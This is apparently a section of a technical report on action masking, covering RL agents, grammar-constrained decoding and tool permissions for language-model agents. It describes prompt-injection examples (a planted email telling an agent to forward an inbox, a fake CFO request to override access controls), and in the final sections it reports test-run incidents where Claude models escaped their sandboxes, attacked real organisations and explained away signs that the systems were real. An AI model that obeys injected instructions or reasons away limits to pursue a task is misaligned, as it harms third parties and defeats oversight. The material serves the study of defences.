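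The predictions were 99% accurate, which is less impressive than it sounds. Craftax has 43 actions, so if errors were independent, about 35% of states would contain at least one. Most of these would do no harm, because the policy would rarely choose the action anyway. The training loss therefore weights each action by

π(a|s) · |log π_true(a|s) − log π_pred(a|s)|

where π is the policy without a mask, π_true uses the true mask and π_pred uses the predicted one. Wrongly excluding an action that the policy favours 60% of the time gets several hundred times the weight of excluding one that it favours 0.1% of the time.

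The table shows average returns in Craftax for three network designs. The "focal" version concentrates on examples that are hard for the classifier, whether or not they affect the policy.

| Training | Mask when tested | Simple network | Recurrent network | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | None | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask only | True mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask and focal classifier | Predicted | 13.7 | 27.5 | 21.2 |
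| Mask and weighted classifier | Predicted | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |
| Mask and weighted classifier | True mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |

Zabounidis and colleagues report that predicted masks lower the score by 2%, but they compare an agent using predicted masks, which scored 43.2, with one that never had a mask, which scored 43.9. The first agent scored 48.8 with the true mask, so replacing that mask with predictions lowered its score by about 11%. Predicted masks also brought no clear gain in final score over the unmasked agents. Their advantages are that training avoids suppressing valid actions and that designers get an explicit model of validity to inspect and correct.

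The weighting suits rules about useless actions better than rules about dangerous ones. It measures how much an error changes the policy, so wrongly permitting a disastrous action gets little weight if the policy rarely favours it. For a safety mask, the designer would need to include the size of the harm in the weight.

### How many mistakes a mask costs

Feasibility classification needs a simulator that can correctly label actions as feasible or infeasible. Reboul and colleagues study a learner that must discover the mask by trying actions. It records what each attempt shows about the mask separately from the noisy reward.

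In one setting, a known list of d numbers, the features, describes each combination of state and action. The mask multiplies each feature by an unknown weight, adds the results to get a score, and permits the action if the score is positive. Each attempt reveals the exact score, but after a forbidden action the learner earns no more reward in that episode. Suppose d is 2. An action with features (1, 0) scores 0.5, so the first weight is 0.5. An action with features (1, 1) scores −0.2, so the second weight is −0.7. The learner can now work out the whole mask, including for actions it has never tried. An action with features (2, 1) would score 0.3, so it is permitted.

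Each attempt whose score the learner could not have predicted adds one equation, and d independent equations determine d weights. A learner that avoids every action it could have predicted was forbidden therefore makes at most d mistakes, however many states there are. If an episode has H steps worth at most one point each, an optimistic learner, which always acts on the most favourable mask that fits its observations, loses at most d × H points in total. Reboul and colleagues construct problems in which every algorithm loses at least (d − 1) × H / 4 points on average, given enough episodes, so no method can do much better in the worst case. These results assume that the learner already knows the rewards and the effects of permitted actions.

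Outside the worst case, optimism can be wasteful. In their main example, the learner first chooses among many doors. One leads to the full H points, most are forbidden and earn nothing, and a few open onto a corridor that gives one point per step. The corridor ends at a set of switches with the same features as the doors, so trying a switch reveals whether the matching door is permitted. An episode that ends with a wrong switch still earns H − 2 points. If H is 100 and there are 20 forbidden doors to rule out, the learner loses 2,000 points by testing them directly. It loses 40 by testing them at the switches, plus whatever it loses while finding the corridor. The optimistic learner never uses the corridor, because it values every untried door at 100 and the corridor at no more than 99.

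Reboul and colleagues' alternative, *λ-planning*, adds a bonus for reaching an untested action and uses only actions known to be permitted on the way there. It sets the bonus by finding the plan that gives up the least reward for each chance of learning something. On 1,000 small random problems, it did only slightly better than optimism when both started with no knowledge of which actions were permitted. Its advantage grew when the learner started with a similar mask from an earlier task, because the learner then knew of more permitted actions to plan with.

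The limit of d mistakes depends on the learner seeing the exact score. If it is told only that an action is forbidden, it gets an inequality instead of an equation, and d inequalities do not determine d weights. The limit is also too high for tasks in which a single mistake could kill someone.

### Known rules and unreadable states

Designers sometimes know the rule but have no program that can detect when it applies. In Sudoku, a player may write a 1 in a cell only if its row and column contain no other 1. This rule is easy to check from a table of numbers, but much harder from a picture of handwritten digits.

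In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) give the system the written rules and have it learn to interpret images of the board. A neural network assigns probabilities to descriptions of the board, and a logical circuit gives zero probability to contradictory descriptions, such as one in which a cell contains both a 1 and a 2. The system then takes the most probable description and masks every action whose written precondition is false under that description.

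The system learns only from whether each step broke a rule, without labels for the digits. If writing a 1 breaks the rule, there must be another 1 in that row or column, so training shifts probability towards descriptions of the grid that contain another 1 there. The system can therefore learn about several actions from a single violation. After training on one such example, Han and colleagues' learner lowered the probability of four related actions, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier lowered only the probability of the action in the example.

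The table gives the share of training episodes with at least one violation. PLPG is an earlier method that learns a soft mask, which makes suspect actions less likely.

| Task | PPO | PPO with a multiplier | PLPG | Neuro-symbolic mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 Sudoku | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
| Placing 10 queens that cannot attack each other | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Colouring a graph (fourth version) | 100% | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
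| 5×5 Sudoku from pictures | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

The neuro-symbolic mask had violation rates of 0.1% to 6.1% across all 16 tasks, and its final reward matched or beat that of every other method. Violations were most common early in training, before the network had learned to interpret the states. Neither version of PPO used the written preconditions, so part of the mask's advantage over them comes from knowing the rules. The logical circuit also matters, because training became unstable when Han and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary network. The circuit's size can grow exponentially with the number of statements and constraints, but the software has to build it only once.

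### Learning from a person who blocks

A person watching can recognise some dangers that nobody can write a rule for. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used this ability to build masks for three Atari games. One researcher watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and replaced every catastrophic action with a safe one. The agent also received a penalty each time it attempted a catastrophic action. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate these decisions. It took over from the person at normal game speed and stayed on permanently.

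Each game had its own definition of a catastrophe. In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. A last-moment correction could prevent any of these, so the overseer, unlike the shield for the braking car, didn't have to plan ahead.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe by other agents, including an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

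Road Runner was harder because an agent could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by playing the second. The first Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote. The Blocker did not detect the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths then fell to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

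Saunders and colleagues also tested whether penalties could eventually replace the Blocker. In Pong, an agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. The probability its network gave to a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped when the researchers ended training and had the agent always take its most probable action, but doing the same while training continued did not help. The likely cause is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. An agent that has stopped attempting catastrophes no longer receives penalties for them, so a learner that keeps training needs to keep its mask.

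The human labour needed is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The 166 was small because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, that figure rose to around 100,000, so collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have required 110 days of watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which agents may need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, the researchers estimated at least a year. They suggest having agents seek out catastrophes early, perhaps in simulation, and calling the human only when the agent nears unfamiliar situations.

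### Reducing the human's work

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when a learner can safely stop consulting a human. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, and it gets no other feedback. The paper proves that, in the worst case, a learner whose rate of questions falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The questions can safely become rare if the mentor's behaviour comes from a known class of policies simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in similar ones. The second condition lets the learner rely on old answers in familiar situations and ask in new ones. The Road Runner Blocker could not ask, so it had to classify the unfamiliar corner by itself.

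Other researchers have had people rate clips from a learned simulator. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had contractors explore a 3D arena for 160 hours while trying to avoid its dangers. They trained a simulator on the recordings, and contractors spent another 10 hours rating clips it generated, including unsafe ones. The agent then planned its actions with the simulator and the learned ratings. In an arena with a cliff edge, this method led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, counting the contractors' own falls, which made up most of the method's total. The agent collected two of the three apples on average.

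*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less of the user's time. A user drives a car for a few minutes inside a learned simulator, then compares pairs of clips and can give safety as the reason for a choice. Choices made for safety count for more in training. Both methods work without constant human supervision, but neither blocks any actions. The constraint is soft because the agent avoids danger only as far as its learned ratings and simulator are accurate.

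On real robots, software now does much of the helping, but people still have final responsibility for safety. In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on five tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. A second learner decides when to let the robot's policy act, when to steer it back towards a demonstrated path and when to run a scripted routine. It also forces regular periods without help, because successful help would otherwise hide how good the policy had become. The human intervention rate averaged 0.77%, compared with 54% for a method that relied on an operator, and the success rate rose from 84% to 90%. A person could still take over in an emergency, and the intervention rate doesn't measure how long someone had to watch.

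*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reserving human attention for moments such as an irreversible contact or a state the policy has not trained on. It also warns against counting the same intervention as a safety measure, training data and evidence of autonomy at once. For instance, if a person rescues a failing attempt, the learner should not get credit for the success that follows.

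### Laws that depend on more than the move

All these methods assume that a person or a simulator can judge an action from the present situation. Many laws do not work that way. Ashton (2021), in *What criminal and civil law tells us about Safe RL techniques*, sorts laws by what a program would need to know to apply them:

| Kind of law | Example | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | Driving above 30 mph in a town | The state, and perhaps a prediction of the next one |
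| Forbidden state that the agent causes | Contributing to a disorderly market | A causal model |
| Forbidden sequence of actions | Careless driving | A record of past actions |
| Attempt or preparation | Attempted murder | Likely future actions and their results |
| Forbidden purpose | Placing orders with the intent to cancel them | The agent's plans and aims |

Designers can handle some of these rules by adding to the state. For example, a mask can block a forbidden sequence if the state includes recent actions, although many such rules would make the state very large. A rule about causes, such as one against making a market disorderly, is harder to enforce. The market can become disorderly without the trading program's help, so the check has to estimate what would have happened if the program had acted differently.

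The last row of the table describes *spoofing*, which US law prohibits in financial markets. Suppose two programs place identical sell orders and cancel them two seconds later. One cancels because the price has moved, while the other was always going to cancel and placed its order only to make other traders think that supply was high. Their histories and orders are the same, so a mask that takes only these as input must permit both orders or block both.

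To tell them apart, the check would have to examine the policy itself, for example by testing whether the program would cancel even if the price didn't move. Ashton suggests that an agent directly intends a result if its action foreseeably causes that result and the agent desires it. A learner's value estimates are some evidence of what it desires. But lawyers have deliberately avoided defining intent precisely, so a court might not accept this definition.

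A mask based on intent would also undermine the policy gradient formula, which requires a list of permitted actions that doesn't depend on the network's weights. If the list depends on what the policy plans to do, each update can change which actions are legal. Laws can also conflict and leave no legal action, in which case the designers must decide which law takes priority.

Designers can avoid these difficulties with a stricter rule that is easy to check, such as a minimum time before the program may cancel an order. This would make the usual form of spoofing harder, but it would also block honest cancellations.

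### An absolute block based on an estimate

A learner can never take an action that a learned mask blocks, but the mask may block the wrong actions or miss forbidden ones, so it gives at best a probabilistic guarantee that the learner will follow the actual rule.

That probability also depends on the learner. Suppose a classifier misses one catastrophic action in 10,000 on its test data. The trained Pong agent attempted about one catastrophe per 80 episodes, so if its attempts resembled the test data, about one in 800,000 episodes would include a catastrophe. If a missed action brings extra reward, as in Road Runner, the agent can repeat it in every episode. The classifier's accuracy on the test data has not changed, but it no longer applies to the situations the agent seeks out.

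Blocking more actions reduces the misses but can make the task impossible to learn. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very cautious threshold and relaxing it until the agent can learn. They also propose further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, so that the classifier gets labels for the situations the agent now reaches.

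## Language models and agents with open-ended actions

Designers can treat a single token, a whole answer or a call to an outside program as a language model's action. This choice determines what a mask can block.

### What counts as an action

A *token* is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far. At each step, the model uses a softmax, as a game-playing policy does, to give a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 tokens. A mask on tokens therefore works the same way as AlphaZero's mask on chess moves.

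Training often rewards a language model only for its finished answer, for example if it solves a maths problem, so researchers may treat the whole answer as one action. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token answers, which is too many to list, but a program can check a finished answer and reject or penalise it.

An *agent* is a language model running in a loop with software that carries out its *tool calls*. A tool call is text that names a program, such as an email client, and supplies its arguments, such as the recipient and the message. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) restricts tool calls because agents affect the outside world only through them, and their fixed structure makes them easy to check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) counts an event as an action only if it has outside effects or matters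 for security. A document that a tool returns is not an action, but the system records it because it can influence later actions.

### Masking tokens to fit a grammar

Software that reads a language model's output may need a database query or a data file in an exact format. A *grammar* specifies which strings are valid, and *constrained decoding* makes the model follow it. Before each token, a parser works out which tokens could still lead to a valid string, and the decoder masks all others before picking one. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a grammar for sums of 0s and 1s, such as 1+0+1. After "0+", the mask permits only 0 and 1, because no valid string begins with "0++".

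Like a classical shield, this mask looks ahead by permitting a token only if it can lead to a legal ending. But it doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose a model starts its answer with A (probability 0.9) or B (0.1). Without the mask, it then reaches a legal ending with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The total probability of legal answers is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for those starting with A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for those starting with B, so only 9% of the model's legal answers start with A. With the mask, the model still picks A 90% of the time, because both tokens can lead to a legal ending.

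*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct probability of a next token v, which can be written as

p(v) · h(v) / Σ_b p(b) · h(b)

where p(v) is the model's own probability for the token and h(v) is the chance that the model, writing freely, reaches a legal ending after it. The mask only checks whether h(v) is above zero.

The distortion can be large even with a simple grammar. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar that accepts 00000 and all 16 five-digit binary strings that start with 1. A model with no preference among strings should produce 00000 one time in 17, but under token masking it does so half the time.

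Restricting a language model to words that a grammar allows may also make its answer worse. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model whose most likely next words are "great" and "huge", neither of which the grammar allows. The model picks "real", the most likely word left, and ends up with "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

A game-playing policy largely avoids this problem because it trains with the mask applied, so its rewards reflect what happens after each legal move. But engineers usually add a grammar to a language model that was trained without one.

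### Correcting the distortion

One exact remedy is *rejection sampling*, in which the model writes complete answers without a mask and the software discards the illegal ones. In the A and B example, 9% of the remaining answers start with A, which is the correct share. However, only 9.9% of attempts are legal, so each usable answer takes about ten attempts. With strict formats, fewer than 1% of attempts may be legal.

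Parys and colleagues reduce this waste by remembering invalid beginnings and subtracting their probability from later attempts. If the model writes "0++", their method rules out that beginning and every other invalid token the model could have written along the way, such as a plus sign at the start. In their example, this removes more than 60% of the total probability after one failure, compared with 9% for an older method that rules out only "0++". The legal answers keep their correct relative probabilities. On some tasks that required generating software test files, the older method still rejected over 99% of attempts after 1,000 samples, while theirs rejected 70% to 95% after 100, which is still between 3 and 20 attempts per answer.

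Özgü and colleagues keep the mask and estimate h instead. They sample 1,000 answers from the model without a mask, label each by whether it fits the grammar, and train a small classifier on the parser's internal state and the candidate token. The software multiplies each permitted token's probability by the classifier's estimate. Correct estimates give the correct odds of 1 to 10 in the A and B example, and the output is legal even if the estimates are wrong.

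The method's simplest full version had an average KL divergence from the correct distribution about a quarter that of plain masking on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. It took 2.5 seconds per answer, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for a method that corrects itself while sampling. It also beat masking on three of four database queries. But the classifier needs examples of success, and it would have few to learn from if the model almost never wrote a legal answer unaided.

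Tuccio and colleagues train the model itself with reinforcement learning. For each input, the model writes several answers under the mask. A frozen copy of the original model scores each answer by how likely it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training then makes the answers that score above the others in their group more likely. Because the scores come from the frozen copy, this needs no human-labelled answers.

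They deliberately sample with the mask but compute the update without it, a combination that Huang and Ontañón treated as a mistake in their strategy game. If the only two legal tokens have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001, masking turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, which hides that the model gave both a low probability. The unmasked probabilities preserve this information, and raising them trains the model to favor good legal answers even without the mask. The mask stays on after training, so the output remains legal.

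With models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat ordinary constrained decoding by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks: translating English into written labels for signs, classifying scientific texts, and finding names. Training with only one of the two scores sometimes gave worse results than no training. The gains also show that matching the correct conditional distribution is not always the goal. It matters for generating varied test files, but a translator needs the best legal answer, which may not be the one to which the original model gave the highest probability.

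### Listing the allowed moves in the prompt

Designers can also tell a model in words which actions it may take. In *VAM* (February 2026), Zhang and colleagues call this *verbalized action masking*. Their prompt describes a chess position and lists all the legal moves and, separately, the moves currently allowed. The model writes out its reasoning, then names one move between special markers. A program checks whether the move is readable, legal and on the allowed list, then applies an engine-based reward or a fixed penalty.

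The shorter list serves to widen exploration. Zhang and colleagues train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. If all eight answers in a group name the same move, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about which move is better. The researchers therefore use the following procedure:

1. Allow every move on the starting list, usually all the legal moves, and sample eight answers.
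2. If none of them names the move that the engine rates highest, delete the valid moves that the model did name.
3. Sample eight more answers with the shortened list, for up to four rounds in total.
4. Update the model on all the groups.

For example, if a position has 30 legal moves and the model's first eight answers include four of them, but not the best one, the second prompt allows only the other 26. The best move stays on the list until the model finds it or the rounds run out. Most masks in earlier sections remove forbidden or useless moves, but this one also removes good moves because the model has already tried them.

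The models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. One baseline used GRPO without the shrinking list. Another trained each model to imitate its own correct answers. The researchers sampled 800,000 answers to 100,000 positions and kept those that matched the known solution, leaving 45,806 for the smaller model and 71,181 for the larger one.

On 10,000 new puzzles, both models solved more with the shrinking list than with plain GRPO, given the same number of sampled answers. The smaller model with the shrinking list also solved more puzzles than the larger one without it. The method also led to better moves in full games against the engine Stockfish at its lowest skill level. Training on a fixed set of positions worked better for puzzles, while training on positions from games against the engine worked better for full games. Because the baselines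 also had the list of legal moves in their prompts, these results support shrinking the list but don't show how much a list in the prompt helps a model obey the rules.

The list is a soft constraint because the model can still write any move. It becomes a hard constraint if the environment also rejects unlisted moves. Zhang and colleagues enforce the rules of chess this way in their full games. If the model names an illegal move, the program prompts it again, and after repeated failures the model forfeits the game. A program could enforce the shorter list in the same way, or mask tokens as the model writes its final move so that it can only write a listed one.

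### Tool permissions

An agent's designers can likewise describe its permissions in the prompt or enforce them outside the model. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compared the two using 200 tasks designed to tempt an agent into calling a forbidden tool. In one, a message supposedly from the chief financial officer tells an analytics agent to override its access controls and refund $5,000. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool:

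| Model | All tools shown, no rule | All tools shown, allowed list in prompt | Only allowed tools shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

These models are small or no longer recent, and Uppala required them to call some tool in every task, which probably raised the figures in the first two columns. The zeros don't depend on the model, because a separate program removes forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it, then checks each call in case the model names a tool it wasn't shown. The filtering typically takes about 1.5 milliseconds.

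Uppala also gave the models 140 permitted requests and let them decide whether to call a tool. Replacing the list in the prompt with a filter raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1%, lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6% and barely changed Claude's. The filter blocked no permitted calls, so Qwen's decline came from how it responded to a different set of tools.

A list of permitted tools is often too coarse, because an agent may need to send messages but only to one person. Progent, a system by Shi and colleagues, therefore also restricts the arguments the agent can pass to each tool. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which include summarising recent emails and sending the summary to the user's Slack account. One of the recent emails contains a *prompt injection*, an instruction planted by an attacker, to forward the inbox to an outside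 address. Progent's rules allow Slack messages to the user but no outgoing email, so the software blocks the forwarding even if the model attempts it.

A language model writes these rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. A separate logical check determines whether a revision permits anything new. Revisions that only remove permissions take effect at once. The rest, 6% of revisions in tests, need approval. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent less useful. In that test the system automatically approved every revision that added permissions, so the result depended on the language model writing good rules. When a person reviewed the rules, no attacks succeeded.

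Palumbo and colleagues measured a much higher cost on the same benchmark. Their monitor, FORGE, tracks which documents and messages may have influenced each action. It can permit an email based on a public document but block one that depends on both an untrusted document and a secret file. They compared it with a defence that only repeats the user's request in the prompt:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
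|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With FORGE's own rules | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| With stricter information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% |

FORGE's own rules cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%, but they also stopped the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do. The stricter rules blocked far more of those tasks and gave about the same protection. Progent writes new permissions for each task, which may explain why it interfered less.

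Enforcing rules can also make an agent more useful. In simulated airline customer service, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5%, though one of the three models did slightly worse. FORGE enforced the airline's own rules on matters such as refunds and cancellations, so breaking one often meant failing the task. When it blocked a tool call, it returned the reason, and the agent could correct itself.

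The soft alternative is to train the agent to choose tools with limited access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach agents to retry at the same level of access after a temporary failure and to request more only as a last resort. This could reduce how often a filter has to intervene, but the agent can still call any tool the system offers.

### When one tool can do almost anything

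An agent with only a few tools can still have an enormous range of possible actions. A *command line* is a single tool that takes text and runs it as instructions to the computer. The 95 ordinary keyboard characters allow about 10³⁹ different inputs of 20 characters. Most are meaningless, but the useful ones can do things like read files, install software and write new programs.

Checking the text of each command can miss the effects of other programs that the command starts. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, tested this with 38 rules from real software projects, such as running the tests before saving a change to the project's history. Checks on tool calls detected 34% to 40% of violations, and almost none when the forbidden step happened inside another program. ActPlane instead checks the requests that any program makes to the operating system. It detected 77% of violations,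 and 95% after one revision of the rules. It slowed agents' work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by up to 8.4%.

It is harder to judge how much useful work such restrictions block. On 361 workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of the 106 harmful outcomes that occurred without it. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that were safe without it. Some of the harm it missed consisted only of text, and some occurred inside other services, outside the operating system it monitored.

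Designers who can't list the acceptable commands can instead limit what those commands affect. An *isolated test environment*, or sandbox, lets the agent type anything but gives it only disposable files and no connection to outside machines. In this report's terms, the sandbox is a hard constraint in the environment's response. It works even for commands nobody anticipated, provided every route out of the sandbox is closed.

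### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several models under test reached systems outside their test environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

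In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to their prompts, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercises had noticed. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

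Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had described the real systems as simulated in their written reasoning. In September, Anthropic revised this view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It judged the conduct misaligned because the models showed biased reasoning, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

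Part of the evidence came from restarting the models at points in the original transcripts with some of the information changed. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when given added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued in most of the reruns.

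Anthropic found no attempt to hide the activity, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always described the environment as simulated in their written reasoning before taking such an action. This time they were right, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

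Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but isolation can fail. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Isolation also offers no protection when designers deliberately give a model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had such access and took unauthorised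 actions online.

### Compared with AlphaGo

AlphaGo could only output a point on the board or a pass, so misjudging a position led only to a bad move. This limit held whether or not AlphaGo understood its situation. In the tests of the Claude models, once the connection was open, the only remaining protection was the models' own judgement, and when they mistook a real system for part of the exercise, they attacked it.

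The prompt's statement that there was no internet access described a mask, like the list of moves in a chess prompt, but no program enforced the restriction. Because the statement was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated.

A language model with no tools would still be less tightly confined than AlphaGo, because people read its answers and may act on them. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that change only an agent's text from the scope of their system. Giving a Go program a command line would add one entry to its 362 outputs. Its designers could still list all 363, but they could no longer tell from the list what the program could do. They would have to examine every file, account and network connection that the command line could reach.
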